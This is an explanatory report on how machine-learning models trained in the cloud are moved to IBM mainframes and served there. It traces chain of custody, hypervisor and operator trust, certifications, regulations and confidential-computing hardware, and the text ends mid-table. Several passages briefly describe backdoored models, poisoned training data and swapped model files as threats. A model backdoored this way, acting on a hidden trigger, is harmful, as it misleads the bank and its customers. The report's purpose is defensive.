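# Security and trust of AI models trained in the cloud and served on enterprise servers

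## How a model gets from a training cloud to an enterprise server

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to examples during training. Many organisations train a model on rented cloud machines, then copy it to a server that already holds their most sensitive records. Running the model there to answer requests is called serving, or inference. In a bank, the server is often a mainframe, a large computer that processes high volumes of payments and rarely stops.

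Because of this split, the bank needs to know that the model scoring its card payments is the one its staff trained, and that nobody has read or altered it on the way. Some engineers would rely on the mainframe and the people who run it. Others would rely on processors that lock out even those people, on signed records of the model's origin, or on direct testing of the finished model. How much assurance each approach can provide depends on the route the model takes and who can access it at each stop. IBM has documented the whole route for its IBM Z mainframes and for LinuxONE, a related line that runs only Linux, so those machines make a good example.

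### Why organisations split the work

A training run needs a lot of computing power for a while and then none, which suits rented machines. According to IBM's guide *Train AI model in IBM Cloud & Deploy on mainframe* (2023), data scientists do not normally train or tune models on mainframes, because the cloud offers a richer set of tools and charges only for what they use.

Serving, unlike training, is better done on the enterprise server, because a fraud score is most useful while the payment is still pending. Yu and Duggirala's *Infuse AI into IBM Z Applications* describes a large US bank that first ran its fraud model on a separate platform. Each call over the network took 50 to 100 milliseconds, and fewer than 10% of card transactions could get a score in time. The bank then moved the model onto the mainframe, beside the card-processing application. Calls then took under 2 milliseconds,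 every transaction got a score, and the bank cut its risk exposure by more than $20 million a year. Yu and Duggirala work for IBM and do not name the bank, so the dollar figure deserves some caution. The reported delay is easier to believe, since any call to another machine adds network time, which varies with traffic.

IBM staff give further reasons for bringing the model to the data. *Enriching Linux on IBM Z Workloads with AI* (Andaluri, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes "data gravity", meaning that data becomes harder to manage and analyse as an organisation accumulates more of it. *AI Toolkit for IBM Z and LinuxONE* (Parziale, Anand and colleagues, 2025) adds privacy and cost, because sensitive data need not leave the mainframe and the company need not buy a separate system for AI.

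The privacy argument applies to live transactions, which stay on the mainframe, but not to training, which requires giving the cloud access to past transactions. Yu and Duggirala suggest programming interfaces for small amounts of data, or virtual views that let outside tools read mainframe records in place. For a large one-off extract, they note that a company can filter and mask sensitive fields before the data leave.

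The finished model then moves in the opposite direction. Parziale and colleagues observe that developers often build models in flexible environments, while production systems must meet strict operational and compliance rules. IBM calls its strategy "Build and Train Anywhere, Deploy on IBM Z". "Anywhere" raises a security concern because it includes places with much weaker controls than a bank's machine room.

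### The basic concepts

The model artefact is the set of files that leaves training. It contains the weights (the learned numbers), a description of the computation that uses them, and often some code or settings. It goes to an enterprise server, a machine that an organisation runs for its critical records and transactions. On the way, the artefact usually goes through conversion, which is any change of form before serving, such as a new file format, lower numerical precision, or compilation for a given chip. A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held the artefact, what each holder did to it, and how each holder knew it was the right one.

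A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, so two people can compare digests to check whether they hold the same file. But an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace a digest stored next to it. A signature addresses this by showing cryptographically that the holder of a certain key vouched for a certain digest. Provenance is a signed statement of how the artefact was made, including the inputs, the tools and the builder.

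A hypervisor is software that divides one physical machine, the host, into several virtual machines, or guests, each with its own operating system. Andaluri and colleagues describe two layers of this division on IBM Z. The first splits a machine into up to 85 logical partitions, and the second, the z/VM or KVM hypervisor, can create hundreds or thousands of guests inside one partition. A model in an ordinary guest is safe only if all of this software works correctly and its administrators are honest. The trusted computing base of a security claim is everything that must work correctly, and everyone who must be honest, for the claim to hold, and engineers try to keep it small.

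One way to shrink it is a confidential virtual machine, a guest whose memory and state the processor shields from the hypervisor and its administrators. On IBM Z, trusted firmware called the ultravisor controls these guests instead of the hypervisor. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware or firmware, that lets a remote owner check what software the machine has loaded. In key release, the owner encrypts the model before sending it and hands over the decryption key only after the attestation matches an agreed policy.

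Signing and encrypting a model does not help if the model was already compromised. Someone may, for example, have given it a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. A fraud model with a backdoor might score every payment sensibly except those to one merchant.

### IBM's fraud model, step by step

The model in IBM's guide takes a cardholder's recent transactions, seven at a time, and estimates the probability that the latest is fraudulent. The data are synthetic and come from a public code repository, but IBM describes the steps as a bank would follow them. The first step is to build the cloud environment from ready-made templates that follow a set of controls for financial firms.

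The company first uploads a batch of transaction records from its own premises to a bucket, a storage area in IBM's cloud. The bucket's encryption keys come from a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for guarding keys, under a scheme that lets customers keep control of their own keys. Encryption protects the data if someone steals the disks, but not from an account that has permission to write to the bucket. The sample code for reaching the bucket uses API keys that the data scientist fills in, so a person who can read the code may well be able to use the bucket. IBM prescribes checking the data's distribution and quality, including missing and duplicate entries. This catches careless errors, but an attacker who relabelled a modest number of fraudulent payments as honest would probably get past it.

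Training takes place in Watson Studio, a development environment that in this example runs inside the company's private section of the cloud. Data scientists hold the model at this stage, and Watson Studio project membership determines who can access the project's resources. Anyone who can edit the training code could change the result, as could the platform's administrators and the maintainers of the libraries the code imports. IBM's wider design includes a toolchain for managing source code and tested models, but the walkthrough never links the trained file to a particular version of the code or data.

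TensorFlow, the training framework, saves the model to a directory with a single command. The data scientist zips the directory and uploads it to a bucket, where anyone with write access could then swap the file. The guide doesn't include a step for recording a digest at this point, though this would be the natural time to do it, because the data scientist is the last person in the chain who knows first-hand which file the training job wrote.

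The data scientist next converts the model to ONNX, an open format that lets a model trained in one framework run in another. They run a converter called tf2onnx, validate the output and upload it to the bucket as well. Whoever controls the converter or the machine it runs on could change the model at this step. Validation checks that the file is a well-formed ONNX model, so a file with tampered weights would still pass. IBM also shows how to open the model in Netron, a viewer that draws its layers as a diagram. The diagram would reveal a missing or extra layer but is unlikely to reveal changed weights. Parziale and colleagues build a closely related model in PyTorch, another training framework, and the layer sizes in their code work out to about 660,000 weights, too many to check by eye.

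The next instruction is to import the ONNX file into the mainframe's serving software. The instructions don't cover how to move the file there from the bucket, apart from a remark that an automated delivery pipeline can pick up a saved model. In practice, a pipeline or workstation holds the file in between and can change it, and there is no check at this handover.

IBM then offers two ways to load the model. In the first, a user imports the ONNX file through the web portal of Machine Learning for z/OS, the mainframe's main operating system. Any account with import rights could load a different file. To check the model, the user submits a sample transaction on a test page and sees whether the prediction is plausible. In the second, an operator downloads a container, a program packaged with everything it needs to run, from an image registry that IBM describes as trusted. The container runs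 TensorFlow Serving and reads the original TensorFlow model from a directory, so anyone who can write to that directory can change which model runs. Models from TensorFlow versions before 2.7 first need their byte order converted, because IBM Z stores numbers in the opposite order from most cloud machines. The check is again a trial prediction.

The model cannot read raw transactions, so a program must first convert merchant names, cities and amounts into numbers, exactly as it did during training. The demonstration does this with a "mapper" that it loads from saved information. Someone who altered the mapper could corrupt the model's scores without changing its weights, so the model's chain of custody must also include the mapper.

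The guide's text prescribes no digest or signature check on the model. The only checks it gives for the file are ONNX validation and trial predictions. A trial prediction shows that a working fraud model is in place, but a backdoored copy would also pass this test. The sample inference calls use unencrypted HTTP. One goes to the same machine and need not cross a network, but the other goes to a server address, so a company that copied it as written could send card transactions in readable form.

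Banks do not necessarily work this way. IBM intends the free portal edition for testing, and for production it recommends a full edition with model versioning, auditing and monitoring. A bank would very likely add encrypted connections too. The omission still matters because the guide protects the data in the cloud with some care but gives the mainframe's operators no way to tell whether the file they import is the one that training produced.

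### The route in 2025 and 2026

Models deployed on a mainframe now go through an extra conversion. Parziale and colleagues describe a compiler that turns an ONNX file into a program library for a chosen operating system and processor generation, optionally using the AI accelerator built into IBM's Telum chips. The full edition of Machine Learning for z/OS runs this compiler in the background when someone imports a model. The file that finally runs therefore differs from the one that left the cloud, and a digest of the ONNX version will not match it, though the mismatch does not show whether the two behave differently. IBM recommends doing the earlier conversion, from the training framework to ONNX, on the same type of machine that trained the model, to avoid problems with byte order. Different administrators often handle the two conversions.

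Serving large language models takes more computing than serving small fraud models, and IBM sells Spyre accelerator cards to supply it. *Red Hat OpenShift AI on IBM Z and LinuxONE* (Pushong) announced the general availability of that platform, which teams use to deploy, serve and monitor models in containers. The article also gave a limit of 48 Spyre cards for a z17 mainframe. According to Red Hat's release notes for version 3.0, serving with the cards on IBM Z became generally available too. *IBM zCX with Red Hat OpenShift AI Brings IBM Spyre Accelerator Support* (Rajadeva, 2026) reported that the combination of OpenShift AI and Spyre cards reached z/OS itself in March 2026. The argument is the same as it was for the fraud model, that sensitive data should stay inside the trusted mainframe and the model should be brought to it.

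The model now tends to come from a public hub. IBM (2025) used TinyLlama, a small open language model, to demonstrate OpenShift AI on ordinary IBM Z processors. *Installing and Configuring the Spyre AI accelerator card*, by BD, Bhagavan and colleagues, describes how to copy IBM's Granite model from Hugging Face, the best-known such hub, upload it to a storage bucket, and connect OpenShift AI to the bucket with an access key and a secret key. The company that serves the model did not see it trained, and all it knows about the model's origin is the name of a repository.

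BD and colleagues include no digest or signature check either. They do tell readers to require an authentication token in production. Their sample call uses an encrypted connection but sets a flag that turns off certificate checking, so the caller accepts any server that answers, including an impostor.

The instructions in *Tech Preview* (Volzka, 2026) copy the same Granite model, about 16 gigabytes, straight from Hugging Face into a container environment on z/OS. Git makes the copy and uses hashes to identify what it fetches, but the instructions don't include a check against a digest from an independent source. In the OpenShift version, every new copy of the service downloads the model again, and the download address doesn't specify a revision. Two copies started a month apart could therefore hold different models if someone had changed the repository in the meantime. The serving software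 has the same weakness because its configuration uses whichever image is labeled "latest". After the download, the server spends five or six minutes preparing the model and expanding its weights, so here the conversion takes place on the mainframe. The sample calls again use plain HTTP. IBM labels this release a technology preview and states that it is unsuitable for production, but people tend to start production systems by copying working examples.

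Parziale and colleagues report that IBM scans the source code and packages in its AI Toolkit containers and keeps monitoring them for vulnerabilities. This vetting covers the serving software but not the models that customers load into it. Parziale and colleagues describe the containers as building blocks to which customers often must add their own security. They also warn about a way of saving PyTorch models that stores the whole model with Python's pickle module. Loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it, so they advise using this method only with trusted models. For models from public hubs, they advise complying with the licence and following the enterprise's legal and security policies, but this advice doesn't include a way to decide whether a model can be trusted.

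In the default setup that Parziale and colleagues describe, TensorFlow Serving keeps watching the model's directory after the first deployment and automatically loads and serves any new version that appears there. The bank can then update the model without an interruption, but anyone with permission to write to that directory can also change the model in production, unless the operator has configured fixed versions. BD and colleagues similarly choose automatic approval for updates to the supporting software that manages the Spyre cards.

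### Where custody can break

This route includes the same nine points whether the model is a small fraud detector or a language model from a hub. A company that serves a downloaded model has no control over the first three.

| No. | Point | Who has control there | Harm possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training data | The data's owners and anyone with access to the cloud bucket | An intruder reads customer records, or plants examples that teach the model a backdoor |
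| 2 | Training job | Data scientists, platform administrators, suppliers of software libraries | Altered code trains a different model from the one intended, or copies data and weights out |
| 3 | Export | Whoever saves the trained model | Someone substitutes another file before any digest exists, or hides code in the artefact |
| 4 | Storage | Holders of keys to the bucket, or of publishing rights on a hub | A writer swaps the model; a reader steals it |
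| 5 | Transfer | Operators of the network, pipeline or workstation that carries the file | An interceptor copies or replaces the model, or an outdated version arrives unnoticed |
| 6 | Conversion | Whoever runs or supplies the converter and compiler | A faulty or malicious tool changes the model's behaviour, and earlier digests no longer match the file |
| 7 | Loading | Users with import rights, and anyone who can write to the model's directory | The server loads the wrong model, runs code hidden in the file, or prepares its inputs with an altered mapper |
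| 8 | Running memory | The server's operating system, its hypervisor and their administrators | An insider or intruder reads weights and live transactions, or alters scores as the model produces them |
| 9 | Update | Anyone who can publish a new version of the model or the serving software | A replacement enters production without the checks that the first version passed |

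## The case for trusting the enterprise host and its operators

Once a model has reached the enterprise server, the traditional view is that the bank can trust the server's hypervisor and administrators with it. The main argument is that the bank already trusts them with the account balances and card payments on the same machine. A dishonest administrator could probably gain more by altering those than by tampering with a fraud score. Adding a model gives the administrators one more thing to protect, but it doesn't require the bank to trust anyone new.

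Hiding only the model from the host's operators would also achieve little. A fraud model, for example, receives transactions from programs on the same machine, and other programs act on its scores. Someone who controls those programs can change a transaction before it reaches the model or discard the score afterwards.

The bank can also hold its administrators to account, because it knows who they are and can limit their permissions, log their work, and dismiss or prosecute them. They need much of their access because someone has to restart failed guests, move guests off machines that need repair, and find out why a guest is slow.

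The argument for trusting the host is weaker for some models than for others. A bank reconciles its ledgers, so a missing payment tends to show up as a mismatch, but reconciliation would not reveal altered weights. A language model that the bank has tuned at great expense may also be worth stealing in its own right, and a thief can copy all of it at once. Existing trust in the host may not cover these risks, so it helps to examine exactly what a host can do.

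### What a guest relies on its host for

A hypervisor has to control its guests to share one machine among them. *IBM z/VM Version 7.4 Security Target* (Hugenbruch, 2025) describes how this works on IBM Z. The hypervisor loads a table of the guest's limits into the processor and issues an instruction called Start Interpretive Execution. The guest's instructions then run directly on the processor until the guest's time runs out or it issues an instruction that this mode cannot handle. The processor then returns control to the hypervisor, which checks the instruction and simulates it, or lets another guest run. These handovers let the hypervisor keep guests apart, but a malicious hypervisor could use them to interfere with its guests.

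| What the guest relies on | What an honest host does | What a dishonest host could do to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation | Gives each guest its own memory and keeps other guests out | Copy the weights and live transactions, or change the weights after the guest has checked the file |
| Processor state | Saves the guest's registers when it pauses and restores them later | Read encryption keys in use, or turn a failed signature check into a pass |
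| Disks | Connects virtual disks to real storage | Swap the model file before the guest starts, or supply an old version |
| Network | Carries traffic through a virtual switch | Read unencrypted requests and scores, or redirect a model download |
| Clock | Supplies the time | Set the time back so that an expired certificate looks valid, or falsify times in the guest's logs |
| Random numbers | Supplies some of the unpredictable input from which the guest makes keys | Supply predictable input and work out the keys that protect the model's traffic |
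| Boot image | Loads the first code that the guest runs | Start an altered operating system that loads another model and reports the expected digest |
| Snapshots | Saves memory and disks for recovery | Take the weights away in the saved copy, or restore a guest that serves a withdrawn model |
| Migration | Moves a running guest to another machine | Keep a copy of its memory, or move it to a machine with weaker controls |

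A guest has no complete defence against such a host. It can encrypt its disk, but it needs the key in memory to read the model, and the host can read that memory. It can check the model's digest when it loads the model, but the host supplied the operating system that does the checking. These measures do protect against outsiders and other guests. Reading a guest's memory from outside leaves no trace inside the guest, so any evidence of theft has to come from the host's own logs.

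Routine operations can also expose the model. z/VM can allocate its guests more memory than the machine has and keep the overflow on paging disks, so parts of a model may end up on storage that the guest does not control. When z/VM moves a running Linux guest to another system, it copies all of the guest's memory, including the complete weights, over the link between the two systems.

### Partitions, z/VM and KVM compared

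The lowest layer on IBM Z is PR/SM, the firmware that divides the machine into logical partitions. BSI (2026), Germany's federal office for information security, reports that each partition gets a contiguous block of real memory and that no two partitions can share memory. PR/SM clears memory before giving it to another partition, and it neither pages memory to disk nor moves a partition once it is in place. An operator at this layer therefore has no paging disks or live migration to misuse. Administrators can still weaken the separation, for example by giving one partition the authority to reset or deactivate another, and a secure setup requires them to switch such options off.

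z/VM runs inside a partition and is much more flexible. Guests can share disks and even writable memory if an administrator sets this up, and one virtual machine can take over another's console if it has permission. A security program called RACF decides who may do these things. The extra features make z/VM useful for running hundreds of guests, but they also give its administrators more ways to reach a model.

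KVM turns Linux into the hypervisor. A guest depends on the Linux kernel and on an ordinary program, usually QEMU, that supplies its virtual disks and network cards. Anyone with full administrator rights on the host can read the guest's memory. Many more people know how to run Linux than z/VM, so competent staff are easier to find, but the trusted code is large and changes often.

A guest under z/VM or KVM relies on both that hypervisor and PR/SM beneath it. A bank that runs a model directly in its own partition does not have to trust z/VM or KVM, or their administrators. But it gives up live migration and uses one of a limited number of partitions, so this makes more sense for a few valuable models than for dozens of small ones.

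### What the certificates cover

Independent evaluation is the best evidence that these layers keep guests apart. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, a vendor states its security claims in a document called a security target. A laboratory tests the product against those claims, and a national agency certifies the result. Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7 and measure how closely the laboratory examined the product, so a higher level does not mean more security features. A plus sign after the level means that the evaluation included extra requirements.

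BSI certified PR/SM for the z17 mainframe at EAL5+ in January 2026, and the certificate is valid until January 2031. The evaluation included the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis. The laboratory, atsec, repeated 71% of IBM's security tests, and all of them passed. Its only new penetration testing was a study of the source code for one suspected weakness, in which a partition might misuse an internal interface to reach another partition's memory. The evaluators concluded that this attack was not feasible. This is less new testing than the grade might suggest, although the evaluation built on an earlier one for the z16.

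The certificate covers isolation, resource allocation, access control and auditing. The evaluators did not check PR/SM's other functions for correctness or vulnerabilities. They also required every partition to be blocked from sending or receiving management commands through an interface called BCPii, so a bank that uses this interface to automate its operations is not running the certified configuration.

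z/VM 7.4 has an EAL4+ certificate from Italy's cybersecurity agency. The evaluators concluded, in the Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale's *IBM z/VM Version 7 Release 4* (2025), that it resists attackers of "Enhanced Basic" ability. The Common Criteria rank moderate and high ability above this, and PR/SM's grade corresponds to high. The certificate excludes z/VM running inside another z/VM, and clusters whose members share a RACF database. The evaluators accepted the cluster links partly because they assumed that all the equipment sits in a physically secure area.

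The same version has a second certificate, based on tests against a standard set of requirements for virtualization products. According to the Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale's *IBM z/VM Version 7.4 with RSU1 and CP service level 0002* (2026), the laboratory did only a basic vulnerability survey this time. The security claims also leave out clustering, which z/VM needs for live migration. A bank that moves running models between machines should therefore rely on the 2025 certificate.

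The certificates for KVM belong to particular Linux distributions. BSI (2026) certified SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 SP4 at EAL4+, including a set of virtualization requirements, and also certified it against the virtualization profile that the Italian agency used. SUSE (2026) names KVM in the title of its security target. The certificate for an earlier release, SP2, covered IBM Z, according to Help Net Security's *SUSE Linux Enterprise Server earns Common Criteria EAL 4+ certification*. That certificate expired in July 2026, according to the certificate database sec-certs. A bank that runs KVM on a mainframe should check that the hardware list for SP4 includes its machine.

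Each certificate applies to one exact version. Slides from the VM Workshop, a conference for z/VM users, list the newer z/VM 7.5 as not evaluated. For z/VM 7.4, Hugenbruch lists only the z15 and z16 as hardware, and only terminals, storage devices and network adapters as approved peripherals. A bank that served a language model under z/VM on Spyre accelerator cards in a z17 would be outside the z/VM certificate because neither the machine nor the cards are listed. On a z16, the bank could have both z/VM and PR/SM certified, since BSI (2024) certified PR/SM for that machine until March 2029.

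Security fixes cause a similar problem. BSI advises customers to ask for recertification when an uncertified fix appears, and to weigh the risk of installing it in the meantime. Installing the fix is usually safer, so a well-maintained host may spend much of its life running software slightly different from the version that was certified. Certification can also miss whole classes of attack. IBM (2022) acknowledged that many certified products from many vendors were exposed to Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let attackers capture private data.

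The biggest limit of the traditional view is that the evaluations assume the operators are honest. Hugenbruch assumes administrators who are "not careless, willfully negligent, or hostile", and BSI requires the customer to select and train privileged staff carefully. The certificates are good evidence that one guest cannot break into another, but the bank has to rely on its own controls for any assurance that an administrator will leave a guest alone.

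### Controls on the operators

Separating duties stops one person from doing everything. On z/VM, security administrators define users and virtual machines, while auditors choose which events to record and review the results. On the console that controls PR/SM, the bank can create narrower roles by removing tasks or machines from two predefined ones. One employee could then restart the model's partition but not change its disks. These roles only help if the bank sets them up carefully. For example, after installing a new machine, IBM's service staff advise the customer to change the default passwords of the two predefined users, but leave the customer to do it.

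Logging makes misuse riskier. PR/SM records all security-relevant events in a log that users cannot bypass and that programs in the partitions cannot read. The bank can copy the log elsewhere, but it must then protect the copy, ideally on a system that the mainframe's administrators do not run. A log is less useful when misuse looks like normal work. For example, saving a guest's memory creates the same record whether the administrator is diagnosing a fault or stealing the weights.

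Change approval applies to the model as well as to the host. A guide from IBM Redbooks recommends a workflow with approvals from development to production, and records of where the data and model came from, how the developers trained the model, and how it performed in tests. If the approver also recorded the model's digest, the person who loads the file could confirm that it is the approved one. IBM already does something similar for its own z/VM software, where each order includes a list of digests and the download process checks every file against it.

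Encryption protects the model on disks and backup tapes and in transit over the network, but not in running memory. The bank can keep the keys in a hardware security module, and PR/SM controls which partitions can reach the cryptographic hardware. However, the module cannot detect whether someone started a guest for a legitimate reason. An administrator who controls a guest that is allowed to request decryption of the model can usually trigger that request. The cryptography also needs checking, since the VM Workshop slides show that z/VM 7.4 lacks validation under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules.

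### What financial supervisors ask

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies expect a bank to validate a model, generally before first use, and then monitor whether it still performs well. Experts with enough independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model. When a supplier provides the model, the bank should still learn about its design, development data and performance, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. The OCC sent the same guidance to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

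Regulators cannot enforce the guidance and will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It covers a conventional fraud model but excludes generative and agentic AI, so banks must choose their own controls for a language model. It addresses whether a model is sound and used well, but includes no checks for whether someone has swapped the model file.

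The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has bound financial firms since January 2025. They must test, approve and record changes to their systems. They must also keep a register of their technology suppliers and secure rights to audit those that support critical functions, which matters when an outside company runs the mainframe. The detailed rules require a policy for encrypting data at rest, in transit and, where necessary, in use. If encryption in use is not possible, a firm may process the data in a separated and protected environment or take equivalent measures. A well-run partition could plausibly qualify as such an environment, so European law leaves room for trusting the host and its operators.

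### What the view assumes

The administrators must be competent as well as honest. Hugenbruch's security target assumes that they will detect any accidental or deliberate change to security-relevant files. For a model, this is only realistic if someone has recorded the correct digest and regularly checks the model against it. Separating duties reduces the number of people who could do serious harm alone, but it does not help if two people collude.

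The hypervisor must also be sound in the version and configuration the bank runs. The evidence of this is strong for PR/SM on a z17 in its certified configuration, weaker for z/VM on the same machine, and weaker still for a host that has missed security fixes.

Finally, the model must have been good when it arrived, because the host would protect the wrong model in the same way as the right one. If someone swapped the file in a cloud bucket, the bank's staff would import the wrong model through the approved process, and the import would look normal in the log.

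## The case for shutting the host out with hardware

The certificates for the mainframe's hypervisors assume that administrators are honest, and the bank's logs may not show when one isn't. The alternative is a server whose administrators can start and stop a guest but can't read or change what runs inside it. Vendors call this confidential computing.

Other people can acquire an administrator's powers, so hiring honest administrators isn't enough. According to IBM (2024), an intruder might gain full rights through a mistake in the security settings, malicious code might enter the hypervisor through an unknown flaw, or a guest might break out and take over the hypervisor. IBM also lists a hardware operator who inspects a partition's memory, the only one of these cases where careful hiring helps much. Logs and audits deter people but don't physically stop them. This limitation matters more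 for a model than for a payment, because copied weights can't be recalled, while a bank can often reverse a payment.

A bank that already trusts its administrators with account balances can reasonably trust them with a model it owns. If a supplier owns the model, the supplier can't vet those administrators, read their logs or dismiss them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the model's owner, the data's owner and the provider of the computers. Each wants to keep its secrets without having to trust the others. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its 2026 reference design describes the usual compromise. If the supplier runs the model as an online service, it keeps the weights but the bank must send its data out. If the bank runs an open model itself, the data stay inside but anyone at the bank can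 copy the weights. Confidential computing is meant to protect both the weights and the data.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, could in principle shut the host out without special hardware. But *OpenPcc* (2026) reports that one such system generates only about 0.2 tokens per second, or one word fragment every five seconds. For now, the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs, and the hardware is meant to keep that place small and inaccessible to the host.

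The hardware can only stop people outside the guest from copying the weights or altering the calculation. It can't guarantee that the payment programs that supply the transactions and use the scores are trustworthy.

### Sealing the fraud model for one machine

IBM introduced its version, Secure Execution for Linux, with the z15 and LinuxONE III. It protects Linux guests under KVM, which must run directly in a logical partition. It therefore does not protect a fraud model that a bank serves under z/OS or in a z/VM guest. Suppose instead that the bank runs the TensorFlow Serving version of the model in a KVM guest, with the weights and the mapper on the guest's disk. The team that trained the model prepares the guest on a machine that only the team can access.

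The team first needs the mainframe's host key document, which contains a public key. The machine's hardware and firmware protect the matching private key, which is unique to that machine. The team must check the document because a dishonest operator could substitute their own public key and later decrypt everything the team encrypts with it. IBM's *Securing a workload in the cloud* describes two checks. A certificate authority's certificate is used to verify IBM's signing key, and that key is used to verify the document. IBM's tool performs both checks automatically. IBM also publishes lists of revoked host keys.

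Next, the team encrypts the disk. The guest must unlock it without anyone typing a passphrase, so the team puts the passphrase in the initial RAM file system, a small set of files that Linux loads early in startup. These files, the Linux kernel and the kernel's settings make up the boot image.

The team must also close the other ways into the guest. IBM's guide advises disabling console logins and rescue shells, and avoiding the random-number device the host supplies. It also warns against predictable names for disk volumes, because a dishonest host could attach an unencrypted volume with the expected name, and the guest might mount it instead of the real one. The host could then replace the fraud model without breaking any encryption.

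A command called pvimg (genprotimg in older versions) then seals the boot image. It computes hashes of the image and encrypts it with a new key. It puts the hashes and the image key in a header and encrypts the header's critical parts. A customer root key gives access to those parts, and the tool encrypts a copy of this root key for each machine the team has chosen. A bank with a second mainframe for disaster recovery would include both machines. Finally, the team wipes the original boot files, because they still contain the disk passphrase in readable form.

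The result is a chain in which each key protects the one before it:

| Key | What it opens | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Disk passphrase | The disk with the weights and the mapper | Inside the encrypted boot image |
| Image key | The boot image | In the encrypted part of the header |
| Customer root key | The encrypted part of the header | In the header, with a separate encrypted copy for each chosen machine |
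| Private host key | That machine's copy of the root key | In the machine, under hardware protection |

The mainframe's operators can't read the model even if they have the disk, the boot image and the header, because they can't use the private host key outside the trusted firmware.

IBM says it kept a copy of each z15's private host key in a hardware security module, but has kept no copies since the z16. A z15 customer therefore also has to trust IBM to guard that copy and not to use it. On a z16, the only copy of the key comes with the Support Element, a computer built into the mainframe for managing it, and IBM tells customers to back up the key. A bank that loses both the key and its backup can no longer start images that it sealed for that machine alone.

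Even on a z16 the bank has to trust IBM, which writes the firmware and signs the host key documents. But the bank already relied on IBM's hardware and firmware when it trusted the host. Secure Execution adds the ultravisor to the trusted computing base and removes KVM, the Linux system around it, and their administrators.

Encrypting the disk doesn't fully protect the model against changes. The example disk in IBM's guide uses AES-XTS, a common encryption mode that hides data but doesn't detect tampering. An operator couldn't choose new weights by altering the encrypted disk, but could scramble some of them or restore an older copy of the disk. The team can detect both by including the model's digest in the boot image, along with a program that checks the model against it before serving. The ultravisor checks the boot image, so the operator couldn't change the digest to match.

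### What the ultravisor does while the guest runs

When an operator starts the guest, the ultravisor receives the header and the encrypted boot image. It opens the header with the private host key, then checks the integrity of both the header and the image. It decrypts the image into secure memory and starts the guest only if every check succeeds.

The ultravisor labels the guest's memory with the guest's identity. The hardware and firmware then block access from KVM, other guests and the mainframe's management consoles. The ultravisor also protects the guest's state, including the processor registers and any parts of encryption keys in them. KVM still handles tasks such as scheduling when the guest runs, but it must request sensitive operations from the ultravisor, which checks each request and gives KVM only the information it needs.

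Before KVM can move a page of memory to disk, the ultravisor stores a hash of the page and encrypts the page. When KVM returns it, the ultravisor checks the contents against the stored hash, so the guest won't run with a page that someone has changed.

The guest has to share some memory with the host because KVM supplies its virtual disks and network cards. The guest passes data through shared pages called bounce buffers. The host can read anything in them, so the guest must encrypt its disk and network traffic itself. If the bank copied the unencrypted calls from IBM's fraud demonstration into a protected guest, the weights would be safe, but the host could still read every transaction on its way in.

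The z16 and later machines also encrypt all their memory to protect it against physical attacks. This is separate from Secure Execution, and it doesn't keep out an ordinary hypervisor, because the machine decrypts memory for any software that has permission to read it.

### Evidence for people outside the machine

A sealed guest gives its owner some evidence by working. If the fraud model starts answering requests with a private key that only the boot image contained, one of the chosen machines must have accepted and decrypted that image. An auditor or a supplier may also want evidence, but the owner may not want to share the image's secrets with them. IBM offers attestation for this purpose on the z16 and later machines. Linux also has a status file that shows whether the system appears to be a protected guest, but IBM warns against basing security decisions on it.

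Attestation starts on a computer that the person checking the guest already trusts, where a command creates a request containing a secret measurement key. The guest passes the request to the ultravisor, which recovers the measurement key with the private host key. *Attestation and confidential dump* (Eiden and Hartmayer, 2022) explains that the ultravisor replies with a keyed hash covering the hashes of the boot image and an identifier for that running guest. The trusted computer calculates the expected value from the image's header and compares the two. Unlike a signature, a keyed hash can only be checked with the secret key, so an auditor can't check a reply to somebody else's request and should send a new request.

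If the owner sealed the guest for several mainframes, attestation shows that it runs on one of them, but not which one. The evidence originally didn't include the host's firmware version. Launchpad's *[25.04 FEAT] [VS2305] KVM* (2025) records that IBM's tools added firmware measurements, so an owner can now require a version with a particular security fix. IBM's *What's new in the 2025 edition* (2025) lists checks of the firmware's state as a feature of the z17.

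### How AMD, Intel and NVIDIA differ

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX also protect whole virtual machines from the hypervisor. They differ from IBM's design mainly in when the guest receives its secrets. IBM lets the owner put them in an encrypted boot image before sending it to the host. A guest on AMD or Intel hardware normally starts from a readable image, proves what it has loaded, and then receives its secrets.

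On an AMD server, a small security processor on the same chip measures the guest's initial memory. It signs a report with a key that is specific to the chip and its firmware version, and AMD's certificates authenticate that key. Intel splits the work between two components, as *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes. The TDX Module, Intel's trusted code for managing protected guests, produces a report for the guest. A separate protected program on the host, the Quoting Enclave, signs the report with a key that traces back to an Intel certificate. The hypervisor helps carry these messages but can't forge the signature.

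These measurements cover the software that starts the guest, but they don't automatically cover the model, which the guest usually loads later. In Schambach and colleagues' system, the hardware measures the guest's firmware, the firmware checks the operating system, and a module in the operating system then measures the program that runs the model. If any step fails to check the next one, the evidence doesn't cover anything after that step.

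Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover them too. The H100 was NVIDIA's first GPU with a confidential mode. It creates a signing key when it starts, and a permanent key inside the chip certifies the new one. The GPU then signs a report on its own state. The verifier checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of the certificates and compares the report with the expected measurements for that firmware and driver. NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its identity and, according to its *Architecture Overview*, also publishes and signs the expected measurements.

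| Technology | What the evidence covers | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Secure Execution | Boot image, identity of the running guest and, in newer versions, host firmware | The ultravisor, using a key that IBM has certified |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The guest's initial memory and the platform's firmware version | AMD's security processor, using a key that AMD has certified |
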